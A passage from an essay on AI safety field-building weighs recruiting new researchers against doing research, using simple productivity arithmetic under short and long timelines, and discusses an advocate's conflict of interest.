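He had an interest in the result, because his own group had failed to get funding from the main funders of AI safety and its ten staff expected to need new jobs soon. He also left those ten out of the count and did not publish the list. But if his group was about to close for lack of funds, it needed money more than people, even if the field as a whole was short of advocates. A donor who trusted its work could have helped it more than another volunteer.

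### When too many people help indirectly

A field may achieve little if most people in it recruit and few do research. The advocate of 2025 made a similar point about governance, arguing that support workers are valuable in proportion to the number of people they support, so a building site with one carpenter has little use for five surveyors. Suppose an administrator makes every researcher in a team 5% more productive. In a team of forty, that is equivalent to two extra researchers, but in a team of four it is only a fifth of one. A team of fewer than twenty would gain more by hiring another researcher.

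Whether someone should recruit researchers depends on how much time is left. Suppose that a researcher produces one unit of work a year, and that a recruiter finds one new researcher every two years who would not otherwise have joined. A year of recruiting then produces half a unit for each year the recruits go on to work. If useful work ends in 2028, someone who spent a year recruiting from October 2026 would add only about 0.6 units, and should do research instead if they can. If it ends in 2050, the same year would add about 11 units. Even with plenty of time, the recruits must eventually do something besides recruit, because a field in which everyone only recruits can grow by half every year without producing any results.

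The objection is strongest against able researchers who give up their own work to recruit, and against funders who pay for recruiters while good researchers go without salaries. It is much weaker against people who can't do the research. When they spend their evenings talking to others about the problem, they don't take a researcher away from it, and they do some good if they lead even one able person to work on it who would otherwise have done less valuable work.
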